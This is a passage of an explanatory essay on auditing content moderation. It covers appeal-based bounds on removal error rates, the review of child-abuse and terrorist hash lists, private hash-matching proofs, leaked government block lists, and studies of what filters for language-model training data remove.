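TikTok's 4.8% reinstatement rate is more useful as a minimum error rate. If each reinstatement corrected a mistake, at least 4.8% of the removals were wrong. Agarwal and colleagues turn this idea into a formal test.

Take a defined group of *D* removals, of which an unknown number *F* were wrongful. The platform later reverses *R* of them on appeal. If every reversal is a true concession, meaning that the platform correctly recognises that the original removal broke its own rules, then the reversed posts are a subset of the wrongful removals. Hence

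*R* ≤ *F*, and precision is at most 1 − *R*/*D*.

The argument does not depend on who appealed. If only the angriest 1% of users complain, *R* is small and sets a loose lower limit on *F*, but *R* still cannot exceed *F*.

Some reversals will not be true concessions. A reviewer may restore a post by mistake, or as a goodwill gesture. If a share *e* of the reversals is of this kind, the minimum number of wrongful removals falls to (1 − *e*)*R*. Now suppose the platform had declared in advance that no more than a share *b* of its removals would be wrong. It has missed that target if

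(1 − *e*)*R*/*D* > *b*.

In the paper's example, a platform with a declared error limit of 3% removes 1,000,000 posts and later reverses 47,000 of the removals, or 4.7%. The limit allows only 30,000 wrongful removals, so the platform has missed its target unless at least 17,000 of the reversals (36.2%) were not true concessions of error. To dispute the result, the company would have to argue that it wrongly granted more than a third of its successful appeals. Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing this break-even share with every finding so that readers can judge whether it is plausible.

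The test can give a result before the six-month appeal period ends, because once 30,000 true concessions have arrived, later appeals can only add to them. In the example, the count reaches 30,000 when about 64% of the eventual reversals have been made. If the platform were heading for 150,000 reversals, it would reach 30,000 at 20%. The auditor can check the count every day without raising the risk of a false alarm, because the test involves no random sample.

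The test also misses many failures. In the example from the first section, the platform reversed 540 of 18,000 removals, or 3%, while the true error rate was 10%. If the platform had promised 98% precision, the 540 reversals would exceed the 360 mistakes allowed and expose the failure. If it had promised 95%, it would be allowed 900 mistakes, and the test would not detect a failure even though the filter had made 1,800.

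### What has to be true for the test to work

Agarwal and colleagues set out several conditions:

- Every counted reversal must belong to a removal in the group. Reversals recorded in March do not qualify if the removals took place in January and the group covers only March.
- The platform must count each reversed removal once.
- The second reviewer must have judged the same post under the same rules, with the same evidence and the same standard of proof.
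- The allowance for reversals that were not true concessions must be large enough.
- The platform must have fixed its error limit beforehand, for this particular group and independently of the reversal count.

The third condition conflicts with the main attraction of appeals. If a user wins because she explained that her video documented a crime, the reviewer had new evidence, so her case does not count as a concession. A reversal also does not count if the platform restores posts whenever it is in doubt. An appeals process that gives users a better hearing can therefore produce more reversals that the test has to exclude.

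The first condition is the most likely to fail in practice. A platform's list of restored posts may include some that it restored in bulk after withdrawing a faulty classifier, or because the law required it. Agarwal and colleagues advise suspecting such a mismatch first whenever the test indicates a problem. They add that the mismatch would be worth reporting, because the platform's precision figure would then describe a group of removals that the company cannot identify.

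TikTok's EU filings report 97.6% precision for automated removals in the second half of 2025, which implies that 2.4% of them were wrong. Maynard's figures imply that TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints in the same period. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok reported taking 258.7 million actions on its own initiative but filed only 169.2 million of them in the public database. The reversals equal 2.8% of the reported actions and 4.2% of those filed, both higher than the 2.4% error rate implied by TikTok's precision figure.

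This apparent contradiction may not be real. Some complaints may have concerned suspended accounts, posts that TikTok left up or decisions from before July. Maynard also counts partial reversals. TikTok measured the 2.4% afterwards. It had not promised to stay within that figure, and the law does not require such a promise. Only someone with access to TikTok's records could match the reversals to the removals.

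Out-of-court rulings cannot be used to estimate the allowance *e*, because they concern decisions that the platform declined to reverse, and *e* depends on appeals that it wrongly granted. To measure *e*, a company could have reviewers judge a sample of successful appeals again without telling them how the appeals were decided.

### The matching limit on recall

Reports from users provide a similar limit on recall. Suppose the platform leaves a post up, someone reports it, and the platform then removes it under the same rules and on the same evidence. The platform has confirmed a miss. If there are *C* confirmed misses and *T* correct removals, then

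recall ≤ *T* ÷ (*T* + *C*).

Nobody knows *T* exactly, but it cannot exceed the total number of removals. With 1,000,000 removals and 140,000 confirmed misses, recall is at most 1,000,000 ÷ 1,140,000, or 87.7%. Subtracting the 47,000 reversals from the removals lowers the limit to 87.2%. Either way, a platform that had promised to catch 95% of violations has failed. If precision is near 100%, confirmed misses above about 5.3% of removals are enough to show that a platform has fallen short of a 95% target. As with reversals, the auditor has to discount reports that led to a removal by mistake.

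If an auditor calculates *T* by multiplying the number of removals by the audit's estimate of precision, the supposed maximum for recall can fall below the true value. For example, if a filter removed 100 posts, all correctly, and missed five, its recall is 95.2%. An audit that estimated precision at 95% would set *T* at 95 and put the maximum at 95%.

The count of removals must include every way the platform takes down violating posts in the group, a condition Agarwal and colleagues consider particularly fragile. Platforms run several systems side by side, including filters, later sweeps and actions against whole accounts. If the auditor leaves one out, she undercounts the correct removals and the limit comes out too low, so the platform looks worse than it is.

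Rulings by dispute bodies add to this count only when the platform accepts them, because otherwise it has not conceded a miss. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on cases from the three organisations mentioned above and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

### Comparing reversals with an audit

Agarwal and colleagues first built a test for platforms that have not declared a target but have audited a random sample of their removals, then found that it does not measure the quality of the filter. The test uses the audit in place of the target. The audit gives a range for precision, and the lower end of that range implies a maximum number of wrongful removals. If the platform has reversed more removals than that maximum, something must be wrong.

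Suppose 10,000 of a million removals are wrongful, and an audit of 2,000 randomly chosen removals puts the maximum number of wrongful removals at about 15,000. Reversals cannot exceed 10,000, so they stay below that maximum and do not trigger the alarm. The filter then deteriorates until 200,000 removals are wrongful. A new audit detects this and raises the maximum to about 218,000. Reversals cannot exceed 200,000, so they still do not trigger the alarm, although wrongful removals have increased twentyfold.

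True concessions can exceed the audit's maximum only if the real number of wrongful removals does too, which means that the audit's range doesn't contain the real number. With the usual 95% range, that should happen at the upper end at most 2.5% of the time, however good or bad the filter is. An alarm therefore points to an unlucky sample, a faulty audit or badly matched records. These problems are worth knowing about, but an alarm is not evidence of a bad filter, and an auditor who treats the absence of an alarm as evidence of a good one could be badly misled.

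Repeating the comparison makes a false alarm more likely. If the auditor ran it on 20 separate groups of posts and each comparison had the full 2.5% risk, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. With 100 groups it would be 92%. The actual risk is usually much lower, because users contest only some of the wrongful removals.

The audit is still necessary because, when reversals stay below the declared limit, only a random sample can show how many uncontested removals were wrong.

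### When the test finds nothing

A platform can pass the test by granting fewer appeals. In the million-post example, rejecting 18,000 of the 47,000 successful appeals would leave 29,000 reversals, just under the limit of 30,000. The platform would then pass, but 18,000 more users would be left with removals it would otherwise have reversed. The same thing could happen unintentionally if managers reward reviewers for reversing fewer removals.

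Restricting who may complain also reduces the number of reversals. Maynard reports that platforms suspended users 1.65 million times in the second half of 2025 for "manifestly unfounded complaints", with YouTube responsible for 1.52 million. Many of these users may have abused the system, but an auditor needs to know about these suspensions before drawing conclusions from YouTube's low number of reversals.

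Sometimes the test cannot detect a problem. If users can appeal only 2% of removals, at most 2% can be reversed, so even the worst filter would stay below a 3% limit. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to announce a cut-off beforehand for labelling such results "uninformative", and to describe other negative results as "no contradiction detected". A platform that declares a very lax limit would have more results labelled uninformative, which would at least make the laxity visible.

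If the filter and the reviewers misread the rules in the same way, neither the test nor the platform's own samples can detect the error. Groups that appeal less often also get less protection, and Agarwal and colleagues state that the method cannot show whether moderation discriminates against anyone.

Nobody has yet tried the test on a platform's records, although Agarwal and colleagues work for a company that has the necessary data. They have written a protocol for a trial and say that one past group of removals would be enough to check three practical assumptions: that a platform can match its reversals to its removals, that it can put a credible limit on mistaken reversals, and that it has an error target set independently of appeals. If reversals turned out to be far below the error limit in every group, the precision test would never detect anything, even though the mathematics would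 still be correct.

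## The view that cryptography can stand in for inspection where material is illegal to view

Appeals are of little use as a check on the removal of child sexual abuse images. The user cannot lawfully keep a copy to show anyone, an ordinary auditor cannot lawfully open one, and a person who did upload such an image is unlikely to appeal. The organisations that list these images also keep their lists secret, because an abuser could use them to find out which of his files would trigger a match.

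Supporters of a cryptographic approach accept that outsiders will never inspect this material. They want the operators of the fingerprint lists used to detect it to publish mathematical proofs about those lists, which anyone can check without opening an image. For example, a user could confirm that several independent groups had approved the list her phone uses. How much such proofs would add depends on how fingerprint matching fails and on what human reviewers already check.

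### How fingerprints match

An exact hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only identical copies. Accidental matches are practically unknown, but anyone can defeat the method by cropping the picture or saving it in another format.

A perceptual hash records roughly what a picture looks like. A simple version shrinks the image to eight rows of nine grey squares, compares each square with its right-hand neighbour, and writes 1 if the square is brighter and 0 if it is not. This produces a string of 64 digits, most of which stay the same if someone recolours the picture slightly. The software treats two pictures as copies if the number of places where their strings differ is no higher than the match threshold, which might be six. Raising the threshold catches more altered copies, but also more unrelated pictures with a similar pattern of light and dark.

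Suppose a service scans a billion images a day, of which 5,000 are on the list. If its software finds all 5,000 and wrongly matches one lawful image in a million, it also raises 1,000 false alarms, so its precision is 5,000 ÷ 6,000, or 83%. As with the commercial moderation services described earlier, precision depends on how common true matches are. If true matches fell to 500 a day, precision would drop to 33%.

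The example assumes that everything on the list belongs there. Suppose someone adds a popular, harmless cartoon by mistake, and users upload it 5,000 times a day. Each day there are then 5,000 correct removals, 1,000 accidental matches and 5,000 removals of the cartoon, so precision is 45%. Better matching software would not prevent the cartoon's removal, because the software already matches it to the list correctly every time.

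In 2021 Apple announced a system for checking photos that users store in its iCloud service. To guard against accidental matches, the company would report a user only if the number of matches passed a set limit, as the cryptographer Mihir Bellare explains in an analysis for Apple. This can greatly reduce false reports. If one photo in a million matches by accident, a person with 10,000 photos has about a 1% chance of at least one accidental match. Among 100 million such people, about a million would have at least one, but only about 17 would have three or more.

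That calculation is too optimistic because it treats each photo as independent. Someone who takes twenty nearly identical pictures of a child on a beach may get twenty false matches or none. Open Privacy's *A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold PSI (ftPSI-AD)*, a critical analysis of Apple's design, describes random matches in its perceptual hash as very likely. The limit also means that a user with only one or two listed images would escape detection.

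### Who compiles the lists, and who checks them

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) compiles the main list in the United States, and technology companies can choose to scan for the images on it. NCMEC adds an image only after a triple review, according to its *Helping Child Survivors* (2024).

In late 2023 Concentrix, an outside company that moderates content for large firms, sent nine moderators to NCMEC's secure premises in Rochester, New York, to examine the entire list (Concentrix, 2024). They reviewed each of the 538,922 images and videos twice, independently, against the federal definition of child pornography. They flagged 59 items, or about one in 9,000. Fifty did not meet the definition, five were cartoons or anime, two were videos that would not play, and in two the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child. NCMEC removed all 59 in less than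 five working days.

This result has no sampling error because Concentrix checked everything. But the moderators worked fast, completing almost 1.08 million reviews in eight weeks while spending only 40 to 65% of their working time on reviewing. If all nine worked eight-hour days throughout, they had about four to six seconds for each item, and 60% of the items were videos. That may be enough time to judge an obvious case, but it is hardly enough to judge whether someone is 17 or 19.

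The moderators also knew that NCMEC had already judged every item illegal, so anyone who agreed each time would almost always have been right. Concentrix does not mention mixing in lawful pictures to test how carefully they looked. NCMEC trained them on its own review system, and Concentrix donated the work, which NCMEC valued at $300,000. The 99.99% agreement is good evidence that the list contains few obvious mistakes, but weaker evidence about borderline cases. It does not show how often companies' software wrongly matches a lawful photo to an entry on the list.

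In Britain, the online industry set up the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in 1996. The IWF compiles a hash list and a list of web addresses for internet companies to block. The IWF's *Trustees’ Annual Report & Accounts* puts the hash list at 2,883,015 entries at the end of 2024, and the *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025* gives a further 317,101 additions in 2025. In 2024, IWF staff judged 58% of the 1.26 million images and videos they reviewed to be criminal, so they evidently do not approve everything they receive.

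A person grades every image the IWF lists. A separate team of five then checks for accuracy and consistency, and according to IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards*, it reports to a different director from the rest of the hotline. *Internet Watch Foundation Inspection Report 2022* describes a two-day outside inspection by a retired High Court judge, a police specialist in abuse-image databases, a psychologist and a security consultant. They checked images and past decisions and found the work consistent. The IWF's own quality checkers intervened in 8 to 10% of decisions, mostly over technical points. The inspectors did not publish how many images they examined or how often they disagreed with the IWF, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from the inspection.

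They did explain that mistakes are most likely in judging age, because a 14-year-old can easily look 18 and an adult can look 14. Analysts increasingly know the real ages of children who appear in many images, but otherwise they have to be cautious about anyone who seems 15 or older. In such cases, two careful people can disagree about the same picture.

According to IWF's *Audits and inspections*, outsiders inspect the hotline every two years, but the latest published report appears to be from 2022. The most recent review by INHOPE, the international association of hotlines, dates from 2018. The inspectors noted that nobody had ever used the IWF's procedure for appealing against a takedown. This is weak evidence that the takedowns are accurate, since few people would want to contest such an accusation.

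The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, runs a database of fingerprints of terrorist material. According to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2024* (2025), the database covered 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts that year. Auditors in many countries could lawfully view much of this material, but GIFCT cannot, because its members give it only the fingerprints. In 2022 it therefore asked several member companies to recheck random samples of their own entries. GIFCT (2022) reports that they found no significant errors, but does not give the sample sizes or the number of mistakes.

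For a small share of the entries, the company had already deleted the original, so nobody could establish what the fingerprint stood for. Under GIFCT's policy, fingerprints generally stay in the database, so one can remain there after the only evidence that it belongs is gone.

Companies can also comment on one another's entries. By 2022 they had commented on 34,014 of the 2.1 million hashes (one item can have many), and had marked 6% of those as outside GIFCT's criteria. GIFCT also expresses this as 0.097% of the whole database, but that would be an error rate only if every entry without a comment were correct, and GIFCT warns against extrapolating from these comments. One of the mistakes was a music video that was not violent, graphic or explicit. A wrong entry does not automatically cause a removal, since each company chooses which hashes to use and what to do about a match.

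### Three kinds of proof

When a messaging service uses end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the service cannot compare pictures with a list of known illegal images in the usual way. Private hash matching methods let a service find listed images while hiding the list from users and the pictures that do not match from the service. Apple designed a system of this type for iCloud but abandoned it in 2022 after heavy criticism, much of it about what a secret list on people's phones might one day contain.

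In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) respond to such criticism with three protocols that let the public check parts of a system like Apple's.

The first is certification, in which outside groups approve the list and sign it digitally, and users can verify the signatures. If someone adds an entry later, the old signatures no longer match the list, so the operator has to ask the groups to approve and sign it again.

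The second protocol lets the operator prove that a particular lawful file is not on the list. If a campaign group asks about a photograph of a demonstration, for example, the operator can answer with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the photograph is not listed without revealing anything else about the list.

The third protocol deals with mistakes that have already happened by eventually notifying any user whose lawful picture matched the list. Unlike an outside auditor, the user can look at the picture, because it is hers.

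| | What it proves | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | The named groups approved this exact list | That they opened the images and judged them correctly |
| Proof of absence | One particular file is not on the list | What the other entries show |
| Later notice | A lawful picture belonging to this user matched | That nobody has looked at it, or that the same error will not happen again |

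None of the three can prove that an entry belongs on the list. A fingerprint is a string of digits, and whether the image behind it is illegal depends on what it shows, how old the person in it is and what the law forbids. Somebody with legal permission has to open the file and decide. Certification can spread that decision over several organisations, which helps if each of them examines the file itself. If two of three organisations sign because they trust the third, only one has judged the file.

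An operator cannot answer every request for proof that a file is absent from its list, because abusers would submit their own collections to find out which images were safe to share. When it refuses a request, an outsider cannot tell whether it did so because the file is unlawful or because a lawful file is on the list. A court or another trusted body could settle such disputes, but it would have to see the file.

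The protocols are still research. Scheffler and colleagues wrote code for Apple's system, but according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, the code was last changed in December 2022, the month Apple dropped its plan.

### Two entries that caused trouble

In December 2008 the IWF added a Wikipedia page to its list of web addresses to block because it judged a picture on the page potentially illegal. The page was about *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the German rock band Scorpions, and the picture was the original cover, a photograph of a naked girl. Several large British internet providers then blocked the page, including the article's text. Because they sent their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few shared addresses, Wikipedia could no longer distinguish vandals from other users, and many people in Britain temporarily could not edit any article. After four days the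 IWF removed the page from its list, citing how long the picture had existed and how widely available it was, though it still considered the picture potentially illegal.

More signatures would probably not have prevented this. IWF staff had looked at the picture, and other groups applying the same legal test might well have agreed with them. The dispute was about context, specifically whether to block an encyclopedia article because of a record sleeve that had been in circulation for three decades. The block came to light quickly because so many people use Wikipedia, but the owner of an obscure site might never have found out. The campaign group Open Rights Group complains in *Informal Censorship* that internet providers do not have to put a notice on blocked pages and that the IWF does not publish the findings of appeals.

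The second case concerns a cartoon that was legal to view. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a mock police crest in which three officers beat a person on the ground. Meta had classified the image as material from a criminal organisation and added it to one of its "media matching banks", which are internal hash lists. The software can also search old posts, and it removed the cartoon in January 2022, 16 months after it was posted. The user appealed, but Meta rejected the appeal and cited a different rule, which the cartoon did not break either.

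Of the other users who had lost the same picture, 215 appealed and 210 won, according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). Each successful appeal restored one copy, but the entry stayed in the bank and could still cause other copies to be removed. The appeals triggered an automatic alert to Meta's engineers, but the entry was still there a month later. Meta removed it only after the Board selected the case.

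Meta's procedure for this bank already required two reviewers to agree before an image was added, so a second reviewer had not kept the cartoon out. Asking Meta to prove that the cartoon was absent from the bank would have worked better, because Meta could not have done so. But someone would have had to ask about that particular image, and users had no reason to ask before Meta started removing it.

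Meta told the Board how many copies it had removed but barred the Board from publishing the total, saying the figure did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. Outsiders therefore still cannot compare the 210 reversals with the number of removals. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta promised wider use of an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends an entry after a small number of successful appeals so that reviewers can look at it again. Meta declined to publish error rates for mistaken entries, arguing that they could mislead because later steps sometimes correct an early mistake.

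A circuit breaker is an easy and sensible remedy for pictures like the cartoon. It will rarely help with a list of abuse images, because it only works if users are willing to appeal and reviewers are allowed to view the images.

### Whether a secret list can grow

Critics mainly object that matching software works equally well on any picture. If a government forced an operator to add a protest flag or a leaked document to the list, users would notice no difference. Leaked government block lists give critics some reason for concern. Critics also question the authority of the people in charge. The IWF commissioned a human rights audit, published in 2014, partly to answer the charge that it exercised powers of censorship without approval from a government, the police or a court.

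Lists do grow, and GIFCT's database now extends well beyond its original scope, though each expansion had an understandable reason. The database originally covered only material from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. In 2019, after a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, broadcast his attack on two mosques, GIFCT added footage that attackers make of their own violence. It later added attackers' manifestos, extremist publications and web addresses that lead to listed material.

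Defenders reply that GIFCT announced these changes and consulted outside experts on the later ones, which is very different from secretly adding a dissident's poster. Governments have no access to the database, and GIFCT reported no formal government requests for data or access in the year before its 2022 report. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* credits GIFCT and a similar industry body with advisory groups, regular reporting and independent oversight. Participants in the discussion it summarises still wanted human rights checks to be continuous rather than occasional.

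There is better evidence for NCMEC's list. Concentrix reviewed every entry, and only 50 failed the legal definition for reasons its report does not explain. If anyone had slipped political images into the list by late 2023, the moderators either counted them among those 50, which NCMEC then removed, or overlooked them. Few people would overlook a protest flag among images of child abuse, even in five seconds. The speed of the audit therefore matters much less for spotting political images than for judging a teenager's age.

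Certification would make secret additions even harder, especially if the groups that sign are in different countries and no single government can pressure them all. It would not help if legislators openly changed what the groups must approve, or if the groups all depended on the same funder.

Each new entry also makes the last audit less complete. The audit of NCMEC's list covers nothing added since 2023. Repeating it would not be a huge task, though. At the speed of the Concentrix moderators, nine people could review each of the IWF's 317,101 additions from 2025 twice in under five weeks. At a third of that speed, to allow more time for difficult cases, they would need about 14 weeks.

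## Whether seeing rejected material changes the verdict

When Concentrix's moderators looked at every file on NCMEC's list, they largely confirmed NCMEC's description of it. Other outsiders have seen rejected material uninvited, because someone leaked a block list or because the filter ran on public web pages and anyone could rerun it. They often found faults in individual entries or in the rule itself that no published total would have revealed.

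### Australia's leaked list

In March 2009 WikiLeaks published a list of web pages that it said came from the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the national media regulator. ACMA kept a secret list of banned pages and gave it to makers of filter software, which people could choose to install. The communications minister, Stephen Conroy, had proposed making internet providers apply the list to everyone (Taipei Times, 2009).

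Conroy said the official list covered child sexual abuse, rape, incest, bestiality, sexual violence and detailed instruction in crime. The leaked list also included the betting site Betfair, several Wikipedia entries, two bus companies, a tour operator and a dental surgery, according to Computerworld's *Australia's Web blacklist leaked*. Security specialist Graham Cluley reported in *Has Australian list of banned websites been leaked?* that his company had found nothing illegal or questionable on some of the listed sites, including the dental surgery's site, a caravan park's site, and pages about poker and euthanasia.

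It is harder to say how common such entries were. Boing Boing (2009) quoted a claim that half the sites had nothing to do with child pornography, but the official list was never limited to child pornography. In *Doubts expressed over ACMA blacklist leak*, iTnews judged from the domain names that most of the addresses it saw could be objectionable under Australian law. Opening every page would have given a better answer, but Cluley warned readers that visiting some of them might be a crime.

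Conroy denied that the leaked list was ACMA's, yet he also threatened a police investigation into the leak, an inconsistency that The Register (2009) noted. A manager at the dental surgery said ACMA had confirmed that the surgery's site was listed. The owner of a canteen consultancy, whose site was also on the leaked list, said ACMA had told her it was not on the official one.

The campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia found that the dates on the leaked entries closely matched ACMA's own counts for the same periods. But the leaked list was longer than ACMA's reported total. The group concluded that it was probably the official list with additions from either a filter maker or older editions. Computerworld took the surplus of more than 1,000 pages as evidence that the government had understated how much it banned, but the surplus doesn't show this if the group was right about the additions.

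Hackers had attacked the dentist's site more than a year earlier and temporarily redirected its visitors to an adult site, which probably explains the entry. ACMA may have been right to list the address but wrong to keep it listed after the surgery had fixed the problem. A published total would have counted the entry the same way before and after the repair.

Conroy called the leak "grossly irresponsible". ZDNet Australia's *ACMA cracks down on potential leaks* reports that ACMA said it had given its list to 14 software makers and would try to close any leaks. Closing them would have made it harder for abusers to get the list, but it would not have helped the dentist, since Electronic Frontiers Australia says nobody could appeal against an addition. ACMA had also banned several WikiLeaks pages because they linked to sites on Denmark's block list, the OpenNet Initiative reports. A page that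 published one country's list for inspection could therefore be added to another country's list.

### Germany's fingerprinted list

The German agency for media harmful to young people, then known as the BPjM, wanted to distribute its list of web pages without letting anyone read it, so it published only a fingerprint of each address. In 2014 an anonymous hacker worked out that each entry combined one fingerprint for the site's name with another for the path to the page, as the hacker explained in netzpolitik.org's *Interview with BPjM-Leaker*. Anyone who knows this method can fingerprint addresses from other sources and look for matches. This is much easier than guessing which private photographs are on an image list, because most web addresses are public.

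The hacker recovered nearly 3,000 addresses and posted them with some analysis. To calculate an error rate, an auditor would also need to compare each page, as it looked on the day it was listed, with the agency's reasons for listing it. The agency's task was to protect minors, so a page that an adult finds unremarkable may still belong on the list. The leak is much stronger evidence that the fingerprints failed to keep the list secret than that the agency listed the wrong pages.

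A German commission for the protection of minors threatened netzpolitik.org with a criminal complaint for "making child pornography available" because the site had linked to the published list. The site removed the link. According to Motherboard, the list's American host, Neocities, also received a threat from Germany and took the addresses down while its founder, Kyle Drake, explored his legal options. Copies of the list had already spread. Drake pointed out that the agency printed the fingerprints every quarter in a magazine that any major German library held. In a statement quoted in *BPjM-Leak*, he also criticised a secret list that offered no due process to people falsely accused.

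A later German leak raised a different objection. A 17-year-old student published a list of the 144 sites that a private copyright body, the CUII, had asked internet providers to block. heise online's *Schoolchildren criticize "vigilante justice" by the Copyright Clearing House* describes them as sites offering films, music, games and sports broadcasts without permission, which is what the CUII was set up to block. The campaigners mainly objected that companies were making these decisions without a court, an objection that a check of the entries alone would have missed. The campaigners say on lina.sh that the CUII later gave up.

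### Rebuilding what a word list removed

Builders of language models usually filter a very large collection of web pages before training. Many use Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Outsiders can apply the same filter to the same pages and read what it drops, whereas auditors of social media can't see the removed material.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, did this for C4, a data set made from the archive's April 2019 edition. Its creators at Google removed lines without closing punctuation, very short pages, pages that did not seem to be English, and any page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words. To isolate the list's effect, Dodge and colleagues built versions of C4 with and without it.

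The version made without the word list has 395 million documents and the version made with it has 365 million, so the list removed 30 million, or 7.6%. Those documents contained 21% of the text. On average, a removed document was more than three times as long as one that stayed, probably because a longer text has more chances to include a forbidden word.

Dodge and colleagues then took a random sample of 100,000 removed documents and had software sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. Some of the remaining 69% may have been removed correctly, since the list was also meant to catch hateful and obscene language. But readers could not have learned from a published total of 30 million pages with offensive words that medical texts were among them.

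They also used software to guess which variety of English each document was written in. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. The software was trained on tweets, so it may be unreliable on longer web pages. Even so, the gap is very large, and the overall removal rate doesn't show it. By these figures, the list removed fewer than 200,000 documents in African American English, and keeping all of them would have lowered the overall rate by about 0.05 percentage points.

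Some of the evidence favors the filter. Words for sexual orientation were the identity terms most strongly associated with removal. Dodge and colleagues read a random sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that only 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were inoffensive or not sexual. Most of the removals in this small sample therefore served the list's purpose, but the rest included discussions of same-sex marriage.

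Even so, the filter's precision in applying its word list would be 100%, because a computer can match words without error. Someone has to read the removed pages to discover that the list is a poor way to find offensive text. Dodge and colleagues recommend that builders of such data sets stop using word lists.

### Ten filters and ten million websites

Many filters screen for "quality" instead of offensive words, which makes a mistake even harder to define. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied whose pages such filters remove. They found 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl with an "about" page, where people or organisations describe themselves, and used software to extract topics, occupations and countries from these descriptions. They then ran another random page from each site through ten filters copied from published work on language models.

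Six of the filters assessed quality and four assessed whether a page was in English. Most of them give a score rather than a decision to keep or discard a page, so Lucy and colleagues examined the effect of discarding the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages. A filter modelled on GPT-3's would discard 33% of home inspectors' pages. Keeping only the top tenth would retain 38% of news correspondents' pages. The filter was trained to give higher scores to text resembling Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users link to, so its scores partly reflected subject matter.

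Simple rules from the Gopher model, covering things like word length and repetition, removed 47% of pages from one group of fashion sites and 19% from legal ones. One of the English filters was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some low-scoring pages mixed English with another language, while others were in English but full of product names or foreign place names.

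The results also went against some of what Lucy and colleagues had expected. The filters mostly removed a larger share of organisations' pages than of individuals' (28.3% against 25.9% under the Gopher rules), although the researchers had thought the filters would favour organisations, which can afford editors. The researchers also found no significant link between a country's wealth and its scores.

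These are still reconstructions. Lucy and colleagues first excluded pages unlikely to be English, then tested each filter separately, although developers combine several. They also note that some website owners would be glad to be left out of a training set.

### Filters on a newer crawl

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters over samples from the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl. They looked for the names of people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and recorded how often each filter removed text mentioning them. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and from certain ethnic minorities in the West. The table shows six of the seven filters.

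| Share of mentions removed | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

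Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most. The results for the word list and two of the toxicity classifiers support this, but the two quality filters removed far more text and removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women. A developer who used both kinds of filter might end up with a larger share of women in the data than before filtering. A higher removal rate also doesn't prove that a filter makes more mistakes about women, because abusive text may name them more often. The study covers only people well known enough to be in Wikidata.

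### Which developers publish their filters

Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and data sets. The reports on Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3, xAI's Grok-2, Mistral's Mixtral and Amazon's Nova did not mention filtering out harmful content. In its report on Gemini, Google said only that it would "perform safety filtering to remove harmful content based on our policies". Some developers disclosed much more, including the builders of RedPajama and of Dolma, the data behind the open model OLMo. The survey's table ends with models from late 2024, so some companies may have changed their practice since. But outsiders could not repeat the C4 study on GPT-4 or Claude from those reports, even if every page the filters rejected were still online.

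*Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) is unusually frank about blocking harmless sites. Its block list combines an existing French list with sites where dating services or forbidden expressions appear too often. The paper explains that the list was designed to catch more harmful sites, accepting lower precision, and that it includes many harmless ones as a result.

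They also blocked Wikipedia, because they planned to add its text from another source. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which describes a block list of 4.6 million domains, excluded Wikipedia for much the same reason. Anyone who obtained such a list without the explanation could easily take the Wikipedia entry for a mistake or censorship. The Wikipedia pages on Australia's list may also have had an explanation, though almost certainly a different one.

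Publishing the scripts that filter a dataset is also less useful than publishing the rejected pages. Google released the scripts for making C4, but Dodge and colleagues say running them cost thousands of dollars. They therefore put three versions of the data online, including the versions that had not been filtered with the word list.

### What Wikipedia rejects

Wikipedia rejects text in several ways, which leave very different records. When a volunteer or an anti-vandalism bot reverts an edit, the rejected version stays in the page's public history, so an auditor can estimate a bot's precision from a random sample of its reverts without asking for access.

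An outside auditor can see less when an administrator deletes a whole page. A public log records the title, the time, the administrator and usually a reason, but in general only administrators can read the deleted text. The auditor can therefore count deletions and read the reasons given, but she needs an administrator's help to judge whether a page should have been deleted. Wikipedia also uses automatic filters that check an edit before saving it and can block it. It hides the rules of some filters so that vandals can't learn to evade them, and the auditor has even less information when one of these hidden filters blocks an edit.

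### Grokipedia and its edit log

Grokipedia is an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. xAI's language model, Grok, writes the articles and decides on changes. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, also credits it with finding details in obscure parts of the internet. Readers can judge what Grokipedia includes, but it is harder for them to see what it leaves out.

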